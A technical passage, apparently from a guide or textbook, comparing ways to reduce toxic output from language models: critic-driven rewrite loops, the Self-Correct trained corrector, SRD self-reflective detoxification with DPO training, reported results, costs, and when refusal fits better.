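The system also needs a plan for when its critic stops responding. From 1 January 2027, calls to Perspective will return no score. A program that treats a missing score as a pass will then show every text unchecked, and one that treats it as a failure will rewrite every text up to the rewrite limit. Switching to a backup critic and alerting the developer avoids both problems.

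### Self-Correct: training a separate corrector

One way to reduce these costs is to train a small model to do the rewriting. Self-Correct, the trained corrector from Welleck and colleagues, learns from pairs of continuations in which the second is less toxic than the first. Its own rewrites then join the collection and supply new pairs. A program picks each pair for training with a probability proportional to

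exp(α × improvement + β × similarity)

Improvement is the drop in toxicity, weighted by α, and similarity is how close the two texts are, weighted by β. Suppose both weights are 5 and the first text is "he's a selfish idiot who deserves a slap", with a toxicity score of 0.81. One candidate correction keeps the complaint, scores 0.30 and has a similarity of 0.8. Another is about the weather, scores 0.02 and has a similarity of 0.1. The program picks the faithful correction about eight times as often. If β were zero, it would pick the weather text about four times as often, which would teach the corrector to change the subject.

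The results allow a rare comparison between correcting a model's output and retraining the model. PPO and Quark retrain GPT-2 with reinforcement learning that penalizes toxicity.

| System | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 0.527 | 11.31 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.218 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.196 | 12.47 |
| Self-Correct | 0.026 | 0.171 | 11.81 |

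Self-Correct has the best scores by a small margin, but it needs up to three extra passes, while the retrained models, PPO and Quark, need none. Welleck and colleagues took the PPO and Quark figures from an earlier paper, and Perspective supplied both the training signal for all three methods and the final scores. A developer who can retrain the generator may prefer Quark's result without a loop to a slightly lower toxicity score with one.

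The basic version of the corrector also doesn't call Perspective after training, and it works on models it wasn't trained with. The same corrector cut GPT-3's toxicity from 0.182 to 0.025. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters and the corrector, a version of GPT-2, has less than one billion, so three corrections add little to the computation needed for a draft. But without a critic, the system corrects every output, including harmless ones, and the test didn't measure how often that damaged the harmless ones.

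### SRD: learning from the model's own corrections

*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* removes the separate corrector as well. Its method, Self-Reflective Detoxification (SRD), runs a correction loop only to produce training data.

First, the model answers 8,000 ToxiGen prompts and labels expressions in its own answers as toxic. A program counts the labeled words and keeps the most frequent, usually 50, as a signal list. The top five for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible".

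The model then answers new prompts while a program compares each new word with the list. When a word is on the list, the model is asked whether the text so far is toxic, yes or no. If it answers yes, it rewrites the text and continues from the new version. Each toxic text and its replacement become a training pair.

The list saves money because the model judges its text only when a suspicious word appears, and a live loop could do the same. But the list misses toxicity that contains none of its words, and some of its words are poor signals. "Not" is in the top five for two of the models because they had marked whole phrases such as "are not capable of being civilized", so most checks triggered by "not" would be wasted.

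The rewriting instructions are a bigger concern because they call for positive language that focuses on "growth and potential rather than criticism". One example changes "That idea is dumb and won't work" to "That idea might need some refinement to be more effective". This removes the insult but also turns a rejection into encouragement. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to avoid honest criticism, which would count as success if measured by a toxicity score.

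### Preference optimisation

SRD trains the model on its pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ordinary training shows a model only texts to imitate. DPO shows it two answers to the same prompt and teaches it to favour one over the other. For a prompt x, a preferred clean text y⁺ and a rejected toxic text y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

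π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the clean text three times as probable as before and the toxic text a third as probable. With β at 1, σ rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.11.

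The loss depends only on how much the clean text's probability changes relative to the toxic text's. If the clean text became half as probable and the toxic text one-eighteenth as probable, the loss would also be 0.11, although the model would be less likely to write either. DPO can therefore teach a model to avoid toxic text without making it more likely to write the intended replacement.

### What the training achieved

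The paper trained each model on pairs from 20,000 ToxiGen prompts and tested it on 4,000 others. For comparison, it also trained the models on the ParaDetox and DetoxLLM pairs. The table gives the toxic share of the outputs, with the highest single toxicity score in the last column.

| Model | Untrained | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | SRD | Worst output with SRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 0.906 |
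| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% | 0.904 |

SRD halved the share of toxic outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, but about 800 of its 4,000 test outputs were still toxic, and the worst was nearly as toxic as the worst before training (0.968). Training makes toxic text rarer, but any given answer could still be toxic.

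SRD's lead over the other training sets is probably inflated because its pairs, unlike theirs, came from the same collection as the test prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also trained on SRD with a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times as high as for ParaDetox, and went through the data twice instead of once.

The Llama 3.2 3B model trained on ToxiGen pairs cut the toxic share by 76% on ToxiGen but by only 20% on ParaDetox sentences, from 9.2% to 7.3%. A developer should therefore build the pairs from prompts like those the system will receive.

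The comparison with CMD is fairer because both methods started from the same 6,000 prompts. Training with SRD cut Llama 3.2 3B's toxic share from 26.8% to 11.4%, while CMD cut it to 14.4%. CMD's worst output scored slightly lower, at 0.902 against 0.911 for SRD. SRD is also simpler because it builds its data without a span detector or Perspective.

Training did little harm to general ability. Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, before training and 47.6% after. Its perplexity rose from 1.85 to 4.44, but 1.85 is so low that the text it generated before training was probably repetitive.

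The training pairs suggest that a loop controls individual texts better than training does. Of the rewrites that Llama 3.1 8B produced from the 20,000 prompts, 0.01% were toxic. After training on those rewrites, 20.0% of the model's answers to new prompts were toxic. The gap is very large, although a live SRD loop would leave more than 0.01% of texts toxic, because that figure leaves out toxic texts that the signal list missed.

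### When training pays for itself

Building SRD's data from 3,000 prompts took 3.0 hours for Llama 3.2 3B, 6.5 hours for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.1 hours for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. At the same rate, 20,000 prompts would take Llama 3.1 8B about 43 hours. A live loop that adds two seconds of processing on the same hardware to each output would use that much time after 78,000 outputs, which a busy service can reach in a day. This comparison leaves out the training run, the tests and the work of repeating everything for each new model.

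Training saves mainly on rewrites, because outputs still need to be checked. If Llama 3.1 8B's drafts went through a loop with q = 0.6 and four rounds, cutting p from 0.395 to 0.200 would lower the number of rewrites per output from 0.64 to 0.32. The share of outputs still flagged after the last round would fall from 1.0% to 0.5%. The real saving may be smaller, because the toxic texts the model still produces after training could be harder to rewrite.

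### Choosing between a loop, training and refusal

A loop alone makes sense when the developer can't change the model's weights. Even companies that offer training may reject training data with toxic examples, as OpenAI did with one TextDetox team's data. A loop also suits systems with low traffic or with rules that change often or differ between customers, since editing a critic's policy takes minutes and retraining takes days. It works best when toxic drafts are rare and users can wait a few seconds.

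Training alone suits a system that produces a lot of text, has no time for extra calls and can tolerate an occasional toxic output. Examples include systems that generate practice data for another program, or that write text offline for people to read before publication. The definition of toxicity should be stable, because changing what the model learned from the training pairs means retraining it.

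Combining the loop with training makes sense when traffic is heavy and a single bad answer does real harm, as in an app for children. The developer can start with the loop and save each rejected draft with its accepted rewrite, provided users have agreed to this. These pairs match the system's real prompts better than ToxiGen does, but they accumulate slowly if toxicity is rare. If the critic flags 1% of 10,000 outputs a day, the loop in the first example yields about 97 pairs a day. At that rate, collecting the 5,957 pairs that SRD used for Qwen would take two months. A judge other than the loop's critic should filter the pairs before training, or the model will learn the critic's mistakes.

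A plain refusal is better when rewriting is unlikely to succeed, as with demands for abuse or sentences whose claim is itself demeaning. If only one rewrite in ten passes, each accepted text takes ten attempts on average, and the version that finally passes may have lost its meaning. Refusal needs a precise critic, because it removes harmless answers that a needless rewrite may have left usable. In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, a system that refused every flagged text would block 198 harmless answers to stop 90 toxic ones. Rewriting each flagged text once, and refusing only those that fail again, would spare many of the 198 and add a single call per flagged text.
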